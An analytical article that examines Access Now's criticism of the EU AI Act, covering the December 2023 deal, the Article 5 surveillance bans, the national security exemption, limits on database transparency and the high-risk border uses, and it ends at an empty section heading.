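# Access Now's verdict on the December 2023 EU AI Act deal

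## What did Access Now say about the deal?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Negotiators for the European Parliament, the Council (the governments of the member states) and the European Commission, which had proposed the law, reached a political agreement on its main points on 8 December 2023. The negotiators celebrated the deal, but many human rights groups did not. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023), a post published on 14 December, was one of the sharpest responses. It concluded that the law would protect police and private companies far more than people.

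Access Now began in 2009 as an emergency team of technologists who helped people get back online when the Iranian government blocked internet access around that year's election. It now has more than 130 staff on five continents, with an office in Brussels. It runs a security helpline for activists and journalists, organises the RightsCon conference and campaigns on digital legislation.

### How the Act works and how it came about

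The law's guiding idea is "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules" (Council of the EU, *Artificial intelligence act*, 2023). It bans some practices, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits. A company may sell a high-risk system, but as the "provider" it must first document the system, manage its risks and make human oversight possible. The "deployer" who uses the system has duties too. Annex III of the law lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, in fields such as hiring, credit, policing and migration. Systems with limited risk carry light duties. For example, a company may only have to disclose that AI generated a picture. During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

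The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021 and the member states agreed their common position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reports 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. Parliament's text went well beyond the Commission's, most visibly in fully banning live facial recognition in public places. Closed negotiations between the three institutions, known as trilogues, opened the same day.

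The last trilogue took more than 37 hours. Agence Europe reported that Parliament largely prevailed on general-purpose models, which the negotiators discussed from Wednesday afternoon to Thursday midday, although France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. It reported that the Council had the advantage on Friday, when they turned to banned practices and national security, and obtained exceptions to the facial recognition ban and numerous other exemptions. Access Now's post covers what Parliament gave up that Friday and one change to the high-risk rules, but doesn't mention general-purpose models.

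### The post of 14 December 2023

Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and the Council's negotiator, opened the press conference on the deal by saying that all outstanding political issues were settled and that the final text had "no loopholes". Access Now replied that both claims were wrong.

Access Now was right that no final legal text existed. The Council of the EU described the agreement as provisional and said technical work would continue for weeks. Access Now cited a POLITICO report that the French government meant to keep discussing the wording, and Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) raised the same doubt about Germany. In NPR's *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023), Daniel Friedlaender of the technology lobby group CCIA also said that crucial details were still missing. But Access Now conceded that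 the most controversial parts of the law were unlikely to change much, which is close to what Artigas had claimed. The political agreement held. Officials finished the technical details at the beginning of February 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*, and Parliament passed the law in March.

The rest of the post is about loopholes, beginning with the bans. Its example was emotion recognition, software that infers feelings or intentions from a face or voice, which Access Now had wanted banned entirely. Parliament had voted to ban it in education, the workplace, law enforcement and migration, but the deal kept the ban only in education and the workplace. Access Now read this as a two-tier approach to rights, in which migrants and people already on the margins deserve less protection. It added that the deal "apparently" allowed exceptions for medical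 or safety purposes, and warned that a school or employer might use them to install "aggression detection" software, some of which labels images of Black men as more aggressive than images of white men. On facial recognition, it quoted Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of the file, who had spoken of a full ban with only three exceptions, and it called a ban with exceptions "a guidebook" to using the technology.

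Its treatment of police and migration authorities was more tentative. It accused the member states of attacking the law's power to regulate the state, but wrote that nobody could yet know how the Act would govern these authorities' use of dangerous systems. It named three matters to check once the text was public:

- whether governments could use an exemption for national security to take any activity they chose out of the law's reach;
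- whether police and migration authorities would have to tell the public about the systems they use;
- whether the high-risk list covered border patrols, forecasting tools and further forms of biometric identification.

Access Now already called the national security exemption a "dangerous loophole", a judgement that went somewhat beyond the evidence. It was also cautious about the bans. The European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* records a remark made five days earlier by Daniel Leufer, a senior policy analyst at Access Now, that the latest leaked ban on predictive policing was too vague to stop any existing system. The post left the final wording of that ban open.

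Access Now called the deal's "filter" for high-risk systems a structural loophole and took it as proof that the AI Act put industry's interests above people's rights. Under the Commission's proposal, every use listed in Annex III carried the same duties. The filter let developers take their own systems out of the high-risk class if the systems met certain criteria. Access Now said that industry and state bodies had lobbied for it as the list grew longer, and that lawmakers had accepted it despite a letter from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and a damning opinion from Parliament's own legal service.

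Access Now also criticised faults that predated the December negotiations. Even Parliament had been reluctant to ban the most dangerous systems used at borders, so protection for migrants was missing from the outset. Access Now also argued that a law that bases its duties on risk protects people only in the limited number of uses that lawmakers thought to list. It therefore concluded that the AI Act was "no gold standard", unlike the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law. In its press release, the Council had just made the opposite comparison, predicting that the Act would set a global standard as the GDPR had done.

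### Where the position came from

In its August 2021 submission to the Commission's consultation, Access Now (2021) initially welcomed the proposed law as pioneering and called it a "workable framework" that needed significant changes. The largest was a longer list of bans, to include emotion recognition, predictive policing, a range of AI uses in migration control, and software that claims to read traits such as political orientation or sexuality from the body.

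That submission explains why Access Now considered the 2023 exceptions so serious. It argued that if people know the authorities have installed a facial recognition system and may switch it on in certain cases, they can never count on being anonymous in public, and some will stay away from protests. By this reasoning, the harm arises however few the exceptions are. On emotion recognition, Access Now cited a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which found that the science did not support reading emotions from facial movements. It added that if police seize someone in a crowd because software has flagged the person as aggressive, the consequences are real even if the software was wrong. For these reasons it rejected even the exception for health uses that the EU's own data protection authorities were ready to allow.

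By June 2023 much of this had entered Parliament's text. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) called the vote a victory for fundamental rights and praised a "much-improved" Act, with bans on live facial recognition, predictive policing, and emotion recognition in four settings. In the same statement, Access Now asked lawmakers to use the trilogues to remove a new provision in Article 6 that let developers decide that their own systems were not high-risk, add bans for migration, and reject any attempt to exclude national security, police or migration authorities. It complained about all three issues in December, so it was judging the deal by standards it had already set.

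The June statement also shows that the filter was already in the text Parliament took into the negotiations. In December, Access Now blamed industry and state actors for the filter without mentioning that the members of Parliament whose efforts it praised had voted for a version of it six months earlier.

Access Now's post of 14 December also omits the deal's partial gains on three requests it had made in 2021. It had asked that organisations using high-risk systems assess the effect on people's rights, that the planned EU database show where such systems are in use, and that individuals have a way to complain. According to the Council of the EU, the deal included a mandatory fundamental rights impact assessment for deployers, a duty on certain public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems, and a right to complain to the supervisory authority. The doubts Access Now had raised about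 police and migration authorities applied to the registration duty.

### The negotiators' case and other reactions

The negotiators acknowledged the exceptions but said they were narrow and had safeguards. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, police may use facial recognition in public places only with prior judicial authorisation and for strictly defined lists of crimes. In the same document, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the Act offered strong safeguards "against any abuses of technology by public authorities". Breton (2023) wrote in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* that nobody wanted mass surveillance in Europe and that his aim was to regulate "as little as possible, as much as needed". The Council of the EU explained the two changes that Access Now disliked most by saying that police needed to keep their ability to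 use AI in vital work, and that the high-risk class should not capture systems unlikely to cause serious violations of rights or other significant risks. Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, told the Associated Press that Parliament had accepted some compromises but that the result was very good overall.

Much of the disagreement therefore concerns what safeguards can achieve. Requiring a judge's authorisation limits how often the police search for a face, but it doesn't address the fear of being watched that Access Now described in 2021, because the cameras stay in place. Someone who gives more weight to finding an abducted child than to that fear will side with the negotiators, and the legal text can't settle that choice. But the wording of the law can largely show whether the filter or the national security exemption is as wide as Access Now feared.

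Other rights groups saw the same gaps but were more willing to acknowledge gains. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations that includes Access Now, predicted "a shell of the AI law Europe really needs" in *EU AI Act* (2023). But it also noted that the conditions for live facial recognition were narrower than the member states had wanted, and it counted the impact assessment as a limited safeguard. Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in *AI Act deal*, gave the deal more credit. They called the impact assessment and the public transparency duties crucial safeguards, and noted that the list of bans was considerably longer than in the Commission's draft. They also criticised the say developers have in how their own systems are classified and the exceptions for police, migration and national security, much as Access Now did.

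Access Now, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch campaigned on the Act together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Aida Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute was more independent and approached the law from a workers' rights perspective. In Social Europe's *The AI Act*, she too warned that the filter might let high-risk applications through, and asked where "safety" would begin and end when an employer used it to justify emotion recognition.

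Industry made the opposite complaint. DOT Europe (2023), an association of internet companies, said that the deal departed significantly from the risk-based approach and reflected no clear understanding of where one technology ends and another begins. Its statement is dated 7 December, a day before the talks ended, and names no provision. It was probably objecting to the rules for general-purpose models, which apply to a technology whatever its use. Criticism from both sides does not show that the law is balanced, because the two sides were attacking different parts of it. Parliament had won on models and the Council on policing, so a technology company and a digital rights group could each have good reason to be disappointed.

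### The verdict of March 2024

Parliament approved the finished text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as Agence Europe (2024) reported. The same day, Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024) called the law a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement. Leufer said that the EU had set "the lowest bar possible". Access Now made five charges in the press release, and by then the text of the law was public.

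| Charge in March 2024 | Access Now's position in December 2023 |
|---|---|
| The Act fails to ban some of the most dangerous uses, including biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing | Asserted for facial recognition; final wording of the predictive policing ban still open |
| Article 6(3), the filter, lets developers exempt themselves from the high-risk duties | Asserted without reservation |
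| Police and migration authorities escape important public transparency duties | Left open until the text was public |
| The national security exemption is broader than the EU treaties allow | Described as dangerous, with the final text still to check |
| Migrants and undocumented people live under a separate regime, with far fewer rights and almost no remedy | Asserted in general terms, as a two-tier approach |

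The high-risk list was the last question Access Now had left open in December. Access Now later signed *A dangerous precedent* (2024), a joint statement in which the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition objected that the list left out fingerprint scanners, some biometric identification systems and the forecasting tools that authorities use to curtail migration. Access Now thus found its fears confirmed on every question it had left open.

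The Access Now release described Parliament's negotiating position as "a very strong text" that failed at the final stage. This was a more favourable view than in June 2023, when the organisation found serious shortcomings in the same position. Access Now also promised to push, with its partners, for the strongest possible implementation of the Act and of "the few rights-protecting tools it includes", and to keep exposing abuses of AI.

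## What do the bans on surveillance prohibit?

Access Now's first criticism of the Act in March 2024 was that it fails to ban some of the most dangerous uses of AI. The bans it does contain, in Article 5, have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. On 4 February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the bans. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what a ban means.

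The European Parliament had voted for a much stricter Article 5 in June 2023. The table compares Parliament's version with the December deal and the adopted article. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the adopted article with later changes marked.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 | Adopted Act |
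|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public places | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned for police, with three exceptions | As in the deal |
| Facial recognition on recorded footage | Banned, except with a judge's authorisation for a serious crime already committed | Allowed for serious cross-border crimes | Allowed as a high-risk use, with weaker limits |
| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border management, work and education | Banned at work and in education | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
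| Crime prediction | Banned for individuals and groups, including predictions from location or past offences | "Some cases" banned, for individuals | Banned for individuals, if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted scraping of faces for databases | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The deal kept the ban on scraping, with no exceptions. Nobody may sell or use AI that builds a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The deal narrowed or dropped every other ban in the table.

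### Live facial recognition

The legal term is remote biometric identification (RBI): identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. It is "real-time" if the capture, the comparison and the identification all happen without significant delay. Police may use real-time RBI in public places only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

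- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack that is a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable threat";
- to find or identify a suspect in a crime listed in Annex II of the Act, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

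Annex II lists 16 kinds of crime, among them terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime.

Police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The authorisation must limit the period, the area and the people concerned, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. In an urgent case they can start without authorisation, but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. These exceptions to the ban apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them and specifying for which purposes and crimes.

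These terms are stricter than those in the Commission's original proposal, though Parliament had wanted to delete the exceptions entirely. The Commission's exceptions covered crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, drawn from the longer list used for European arrest warrants. In urgent cases, police could request authorisation during or after the operation, with no deadline.

Breton described a "full ban…with only three exceptions." There are three exceptions, but they cover 16 kinds of crime, so the ban isn't full. The wording on terrorism is also loose. A threat to life must be imminent, but a terrorist attack need only be foreseeable, and a government could plausibly say that about many large public events. Access Now called the result a "guidebook" to using the technology, and most of the text on remote biometric identification in Article 5 does consist of instructions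 for its use. But the comparison leaves out that police need a national law before they can follow those instructions. The Commission's guidelines also rule out the broadest uses. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, police may not use live facial recognition to identify a shoplifter, or deploy it in an untargeted way.

Lawmakers accepted much of Access Now's argument about the harm. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles in the text published by the Council of the EU, they acknowledged that live identification can "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling. But they judged that the three permitted purposes can outweigh that harm.

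Parliament's ban on live remote biometric identification (RBI) would have covered everyone, but Article 5 restricts only its use by law enforcement. A shop or stadium that wants to scan faces must instead comply with the GDPR, under which national data protection authorities have already prohibited some uses. Article 5 also doesn't ban the sale of live RBI, so companies can go on developing such systems.

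When the final text appeared, Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, found weaknesses in the supervision of police. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reports that police must notify two supervisory authorities of each use, but don't have to do so when they request authorisation. The authorities may therefore learn of an operation only afterwards, and they have no right to its sensitive operational details. Korff also warned that systems being tested in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for new products, don't need a rights assessment or registration, and that police might use such a system in an emergency.

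### Did the Act legalise it?

A 2016 directive on police data already let member states authorise the processing of biometric data where strictly necessary, and it contained no list of permitted purposes for live facial recognition. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi was therefore mostly wrong about the law when she said, in a statement quoted by the European AI Fund, that the EU had for the first time "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". According to the recitals, Article 5 takes precedence over the directive, and police can no longer rely on the directive to justify a live search for a purpose Article 5 does not list. Under the recitals, the Act is also not meant to provide the legal basis for processing the data, and states may refuse to allow live remote biometric identification at all. In February 2024 the Commission reminded governments that they could adopt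 stricter rules.

A country that passed no new law therefore ended up with tighter limits than before. Ireland and Denmark are exceptions because their opt-outs from EU justice policy largely exempt their police from this ban.

EDRi's claim makes more sense as a political prediction. A government that wants live facial recognition can now present its bill as an application of EU law, with a list of purposes that Parliament itself approved. *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, a statement by the Reclaim Your Face coalition, similarly argued that the EU had set conditions for a practice it could have banned. The worry about how governments will behave is reasonable, but Article 5 doesn't oblige any of them to introduce the technology.

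### Recorded footage

The Act treats searches of recorded footage, or "post" RBI, more leniently than live searches. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told WIRED that both forms "destroy anonymity in public spaces". Police can use live cameras to identify someone standing in a train station now, and stored images to work out that the same person also visited the station, a bank and a supermarket yesterday. On this argument, searching recorded footage may reveal more, because it can reconstruct someone's movements even if nobody was looking for that person at the time.

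According to the recitals, live searches are worse because they have an immediate effect and leave little opportunity to check or correct a result. That is a good reason to worry about wrong matches, since a mistake can lead to a wrongful arrest within minutes. It doesn't address Leufer's objection, which also applies when the match is correct.

Parliament had wanted to ban searches of recorded footage unless a judge authorised a targeted search connected to a serious crime that had already taken place. According to Reclaim Your Face, the December deal still limited these searches to serious cross-border crimes, but member states had that limit deleted in the technical talks that followed. Access Now had warned on 14 December that these talks could still change the law.

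The adopted rule is in Article 26(10), among the duties for high-risk systems. Police who search recordings for a suspect need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it to identify a possible suspect for the first time, if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Searches must not be untargeted, but a link to any criminal offence, or to a foreseeable threat of one, is enough to meet this requirement. These limits will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that amends the Act, postponed the duties for such systems.

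Hungary shows why the line between live and recorded searches matters. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that it considered harmful to children, a measure aimed at Budapest Pride, and let police use facial recognition to identify people who took part. Attending a banned march is a minor offence punishable by a fine, far short of the four-year threshold, so Article 5 would prohibit police from identifying marchers live. Article 5 does not apply if police compare photographs with a database days later, though the prospect of that can deter people from marching just as much. To stop police from evading the ban by waiting a little, the Act counts "limited short delays" as real-time, but it doesn't say how long they can be.

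### Emotion recognition

The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education was a gain. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain it. But police and migration authorities may still use the technology, which the Act treats as high-risk. Reclaim Your Face gave the example of police software that is supposed to detect lies.

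The recitals make it hard to defend limiting the ban on emotion recognition to work and education. Lawmakers wrote that there are "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express them the same way. These problems also arise at borders. Lawmakers justified the ban at work and in education by the imbalance of power there. A border guard who interviews an asylum seeker has at least as much power as an employer, so the same reasoning supports the wider ban that Parliament had adopted. The recital on emotion recognition does not explain why the final ban is narrower.

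The final text confirmed the exception for medical and safety reasons that Access Now had called a gaping loophole. The Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, and an employer may not use the exception to monitor stress in general. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the ban doesn't cover a system that warns a pilot or driver of fatigue, because fatigue is a physical state and not an emotion. Software that infers emotions from written text is also outside the ban, because it doesn't use biometric data.

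The guidelines make it harder to install "aggression detection" in a school or workplace, the use Access Now feared. An employer could not justify it as a way to prevent theft, but could still argue that it prevents assaults. A court might reject that argument, and EU anti-discrimination law would apply either way. So the loophole is smaller than Access Now suggested in 2023, but it still exists.

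### The evidence on "aggression detection"

Access Now's claim that these systems are biased against Black men probably comes from a test by Lauren Rhue, a business school researcher. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue ran photographs of NBA players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The sample was 400 portraits from the 2016–17 season, according to Rhue's article in The Conversation, *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*. The players were similar in age, clothing and fitness, and all looked at the camera.

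On average, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service rated them as three times as contemptuous. Differences in how much the players smiled did not explain the gap. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, almost the same smile score (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100), but rated Collison's expression as 27% angry and Hayward's as 0.13%. Face++ rated Black players as angrier however much they smiled, while the gap in Microsoft's scores disappeared as the smiles widened.

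This is good evidence of bias in two products as they were in 2018. But neither was an aggression detector, and a posed portrait is very different from camera footage of a school corridor.

A newer test had a similar result. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) ran two research models on a large collection of faces that human observers had labelled by race, and examined 2,650 of the results. They counted how many of the people to whom the models had assigned a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness, were smiling. The share was 23.4% for people seen as white, 33% for people seen as Black, 35.6% for people seen as East Asian and 37.7% for people seen as Southeast Asian. However, the shares would also differ if some groups smiled more often in the photographs.

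Access Now was therefore right that emotion software can read Black faces more negatively than white ones, but its more specific claim about products sold to detect aggression goes beyond what these two studies found.

### Predictive policing

Article 5 bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The recitals list characteristics that are not enough for such a prediction, such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

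Parliament's ban did not contain the word "solely". It also covered predictions about groups, administrative offences, and predictions based on a person's location or past crimes. The adopted ban leaves out three kinds of system:

- tools that help an officer assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime;
- tools that do not profile individuals, such as software that looks for suspicious transactions by companies or predicts where customs officers will find drugs;
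- tools that predict where crime will happen.

The last of these may be the largest gap. Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation, said that police across Europe widely use geographic prediction and that it reinforces racism in policing. This can happen when a forecast sends more patrols to a district. They record more offences there, and those records raise the next forecast.

The adopted text is clearer than the leaked draft, which Leufer thought would have stopped no existing system. Because profiling covers any automated evaluation of personal data, a police force can't avoid the ban just by feeding more data about a person into the software. But it may avoid the ban by having an officer weigh the score together with other evidence, which most forces would say their officers already do. In practice, the adopted ban may therefore stop few if any existing systems, much as Leufer predicted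 of the draft.

### The bans added in 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two bans to Article 5, neither of which concerns surveillance. They cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Companies may not supply a system designed for either purpose. They are also liable if a system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and they have not taken reasonable precautions. Users break the law only if they produce the material on purpose.

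A month earlier, in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), Access Now and eight other organisations had criticised how these bans came about. They agreed that the harms are severe, but said that lawmakers had rushed and bypassed the yearly review of bans that the Act already provides for. They also warned that the ban on intimate images was broad enough to affect sex workers and health information. They mainly contrasted the bans with what lawmakers had left alone: emotion recognition in policing and migration, the "opaque" health and safety exception, and the export of systems that companies may not sell in the EU. They called this a "selective recognition of harms".

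The contrast is fair in one respect, because lawmakers had described emotion recognition as scientifically doubtful in the Act itself and so didn't need new evidence to extend that ban. But the two cases were never politically equal. Unlike a ban on "nudification" apps, a ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards takes power away from governments, and the member states had already refused one in 2023.

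## What were police, migration and security authorities exempted from?

The bans leave police and border authorities free to use much of the technology that Access Now wanted to outlaw, so it matters a great deal who can check how they use it. In December 2023, Access Now had open questions about the national security exemption, the duty to tell the public about AI systems, and the list of high-risk uses. Most of its fears about public information came true in the adopted law, but the results on national security and the high-risk list are more mixed.

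Access Now had already raised these concerns with the negotiators. *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), a letter dated 29 November from Access Now and 14 other organisations, asked the member states for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places and on other unacceptable police uses. It also opposed "arbitrary exemptions" for national security, migration control or law enforcement, and called for full public accountability for the riskiest systems. On 8 December, during the last trilogue, more than 50 organisations signed EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), which repeated these demands in angrier terms and added that companies should not be able to export systems that the EU bans at home. The signatories did not get what they wanted on exports, national security or secrecy.

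### National security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who the user is, so a police force or a private contractor can benefit from it as well as an intelligence service.

The word "exclusively" limits the national security exemption considerably. If a company sells the same face-matching software to an intelligence service and to the police, the software also has a purpose besides national security. The company must therefore comply with the Act, and so must the police when they investigate ordinary crime. Only the intelligence service's own use is exempt. But a government can buy a separate system for national security alone, and Article 2(3) doesn't require it to notify anyone or give reasons.

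In March 2024 Access Now went further and said that the national security exemption was broader than the EU treaties allow. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state, but the EU's Court of Justice has read that sentence narrowly. In October 2020 it ruled on a British system for collecting communications data in bulk (*Privacy International*) and on French and Belgian rules that made telecoms companies store such data (*La Quadrature du Net*). The governments argued that EU law did not apply because the purpose was national security, but the Court held that this purpose alone does not release a state from EU law. The EU's rules on privacy in electronic communications applied because the laws placed duties on companies. They would not have applied if the states had collected the data themselves without involving the companies.

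Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, sees a conflict between these rulings and Article 2(3), which exempts national security work "regardless of the type of entity" that carries it out. In an interview with Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Vogiatzoglou said that private companies remain subject to EU law even when they do such work, and that states must justify any exception. (Vogiatzoglou had also signed the letter of 8 December.)

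This supports only part of Access Now's charge. The Court was interpreting privacy rules that the EU had already adopted. It did not hold that every new EU law must regulate companies that work for intelligence services, and a law does not breach the treaties merely because it covers less than it could. A more accurate charge would be that the exemption is broader than the treaties require. Data protection law can still apply to a company that the AI Act exempts.

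The rulings also give less reason to fear that governments can exempt any activity they like. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, and distinguished it from the fight against crime, even serious crime. Maggiore and her colleagues wrote that police with national security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance, but an ordinary demonstration would not be a national security threat under the Court's definition. In *Automating Authority*, Statewatch, which monitors European policing, also expects the exemption to be more complicated in practice and the question to reach the Court.

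But somebody has to bring a case, and it's hard to challenge a system that nobody outside the government knows about. Hungary's use of facial recognition against banned marches may become an early test. According to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Hungary had not invoked the exemption, though it easily could. Three civil liberties organisations have asked the Commission to open proceedings against Hungary for breaking the Act.

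### What the public can find out

The Act creates an EU database in which providers must register high-risk systems and public authorities must register their use of them. Most of the database is public, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a "secure non-public section", according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems can access that section. Those national authorities are mostly data protection authorities, which Statewatch describes as underfunded.

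The non-public entries are also shorter. For example, a welfare agency that uses AI to decide who qualifies for a benefit and a border authority that uses AI to score travellers for the risk of irregular migration are both using high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists what each entry must contain, but Article 49 exempts the border authority from several items.

| Information | Welfare agency | Border authority |
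|---|---|---|
| Supplier, product name and intended purpose | Public | Supervisors only |
| Authority that uses the system | Public | Supervisors only |
| Countries where the system is available | Public | Supervisors only |
| Short description of the data and the operating logic | Public | Not in the database |
| Instructions for use | Public | Not in the database |
| Summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment | Public | Not in the database |
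| Summary of the data protection impact assessment, if there is one | Public | Not in the database |

A journalist could use the database to look up the welfare agency, read which groups it expects the system to affect and ask whether its precautions are adequate, but could not learn from it that the border authority has a system at all. Access Now had asked in December whether these authorities would face public scrutiny, and they won't face it through the database.

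The border authority must still assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. It must describe who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to its supervisor. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, it may not have to send them if the supervisor has allowed the system under an emergency procedure, for example for exceptional reasons of public security. In a joint statement, AlgorithmWatch (2024) warned that governments often misuse this justification. The risk is real but limited, because the supervisor has had to approve the system and so knows that it exists.

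Supervisors' formal powers are fairly strong. If a police or immigration authority develops its own system, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only staff with security clearance may read them. But Article 78 obliges the authority to show supervisors the documents immediately on request or hand over a copy, so Statewatch goes too far in concluding that the authorities control their supervisors' access. The more serious restriction is that national authorities and the Commission may not include "sensitive operational data" when they exchange confidential information. The term covers details whose disclosure could endanger criminal proceedings, but Statewatch points out that the Act does not settle who decides what falls under it.

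### The change to Article 77

Because the public can't see these entries, oversight depends heavily on independent bodies such as equality commissions and national human rights institutions. The original Article 77 let them demand any document that the Act requires for a high-risk system, and they only had to inform the supervisory authority of the request. Under the 2026 amendment, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, they must ask the supervisory authority for the documents instead. The supervisory authority must provide what they need "without undue delay", if necessary by obtaining it from the provider or the authority that uses the system.

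In the joint paper of June 2026, EDRi, Access Now and their partners objected that the extra step would cause delay and weaken independent oversight, especially of police and migration systems. Ireland's human rights and equality commission, the IHREC, had complained to the Irish government that the amendments were going ahead without an adequate impact assessment. The new text has some advantages, because the bodies can now ask for documents in machine-readable form, they keep any powers they have under other laws, and a supervisor may find it easier than an equality body to get a reply from a reluctant police force.

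How well this works for a border system will depend on whether rights bodies know the system exists. Article 49 gives them access to the non-public section only if they are also the supervisors. An equality commission that suspects discrimination at a border may therefore have to ask an authority for papers about a system without knowing the system's name.

### Which border systems are high-risk

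Annex III of the Act lists four uses of AI in migration, asylum and border control:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- assessments of the risk that a person poses, including the risk of irregular migration;
- help with examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, including judgements about evidence;
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when checking travel documents.

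The fourth entry on the list largely covers border surveillance, which Access Now had been unsure about. The European Commission's page of examples, *Migration, asylum and border control management*, includes surveillance towers, drones and satellite services that spot people near a border and alert a patrol. The same technology is not covered if its only purpose is to rescue people at sea.

The list of high-risk systems mostly leaves out forecasting. Software that predicts how many people will take a certain route is not high-risk if it identifies nobody. The list applies once an authority uses such statistics to flag a named traveller. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, a group of organisations and scholars that includes Access Now and campaigns against surveillance of migrants, fears that governments will use forecasts to stop people before they can ask for asylum. Access Now's concern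 was justified on this point, because a government can do that without singling anyone out, by sending more patrols to the route.

The Commission makes a similarly fine distinction for vehicles. A system that flags cars with unusually long journey times for a technical inspection is not high-risk, even if border guards then routinely check the passengers. It is high-risk if it issues an alert about the driver.

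The Commission counts live facial recognition at a border crossing as high-risk because the system searches for a face among many. The high-risk list generally excludes one-to-one checks that travellers are who they claim to be, and software that detects forged passports. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog objects that one-to-one checks can discriminate too, and that the Act has no specific rules for biometric identification at borders, where officers may treat skin colour as a sign of migration status.

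The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition said in March 2024 that the list left out "biometric identification systems" and fingerprint scanners. This was too broad a claim about borders, because the fourth entry expressly mentions identifying people, but it is more accurate for the police. Their part of the list covers lie detectors, profiling during investigations, and tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will commit a crime or become a victim of one. Biometric identification is included there only if it is "remote", which excludes a scanner that someone has to touch. The police part also omits software that predicts where crime will happen, which the bans don't cover either.

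### The databases that have until 2030

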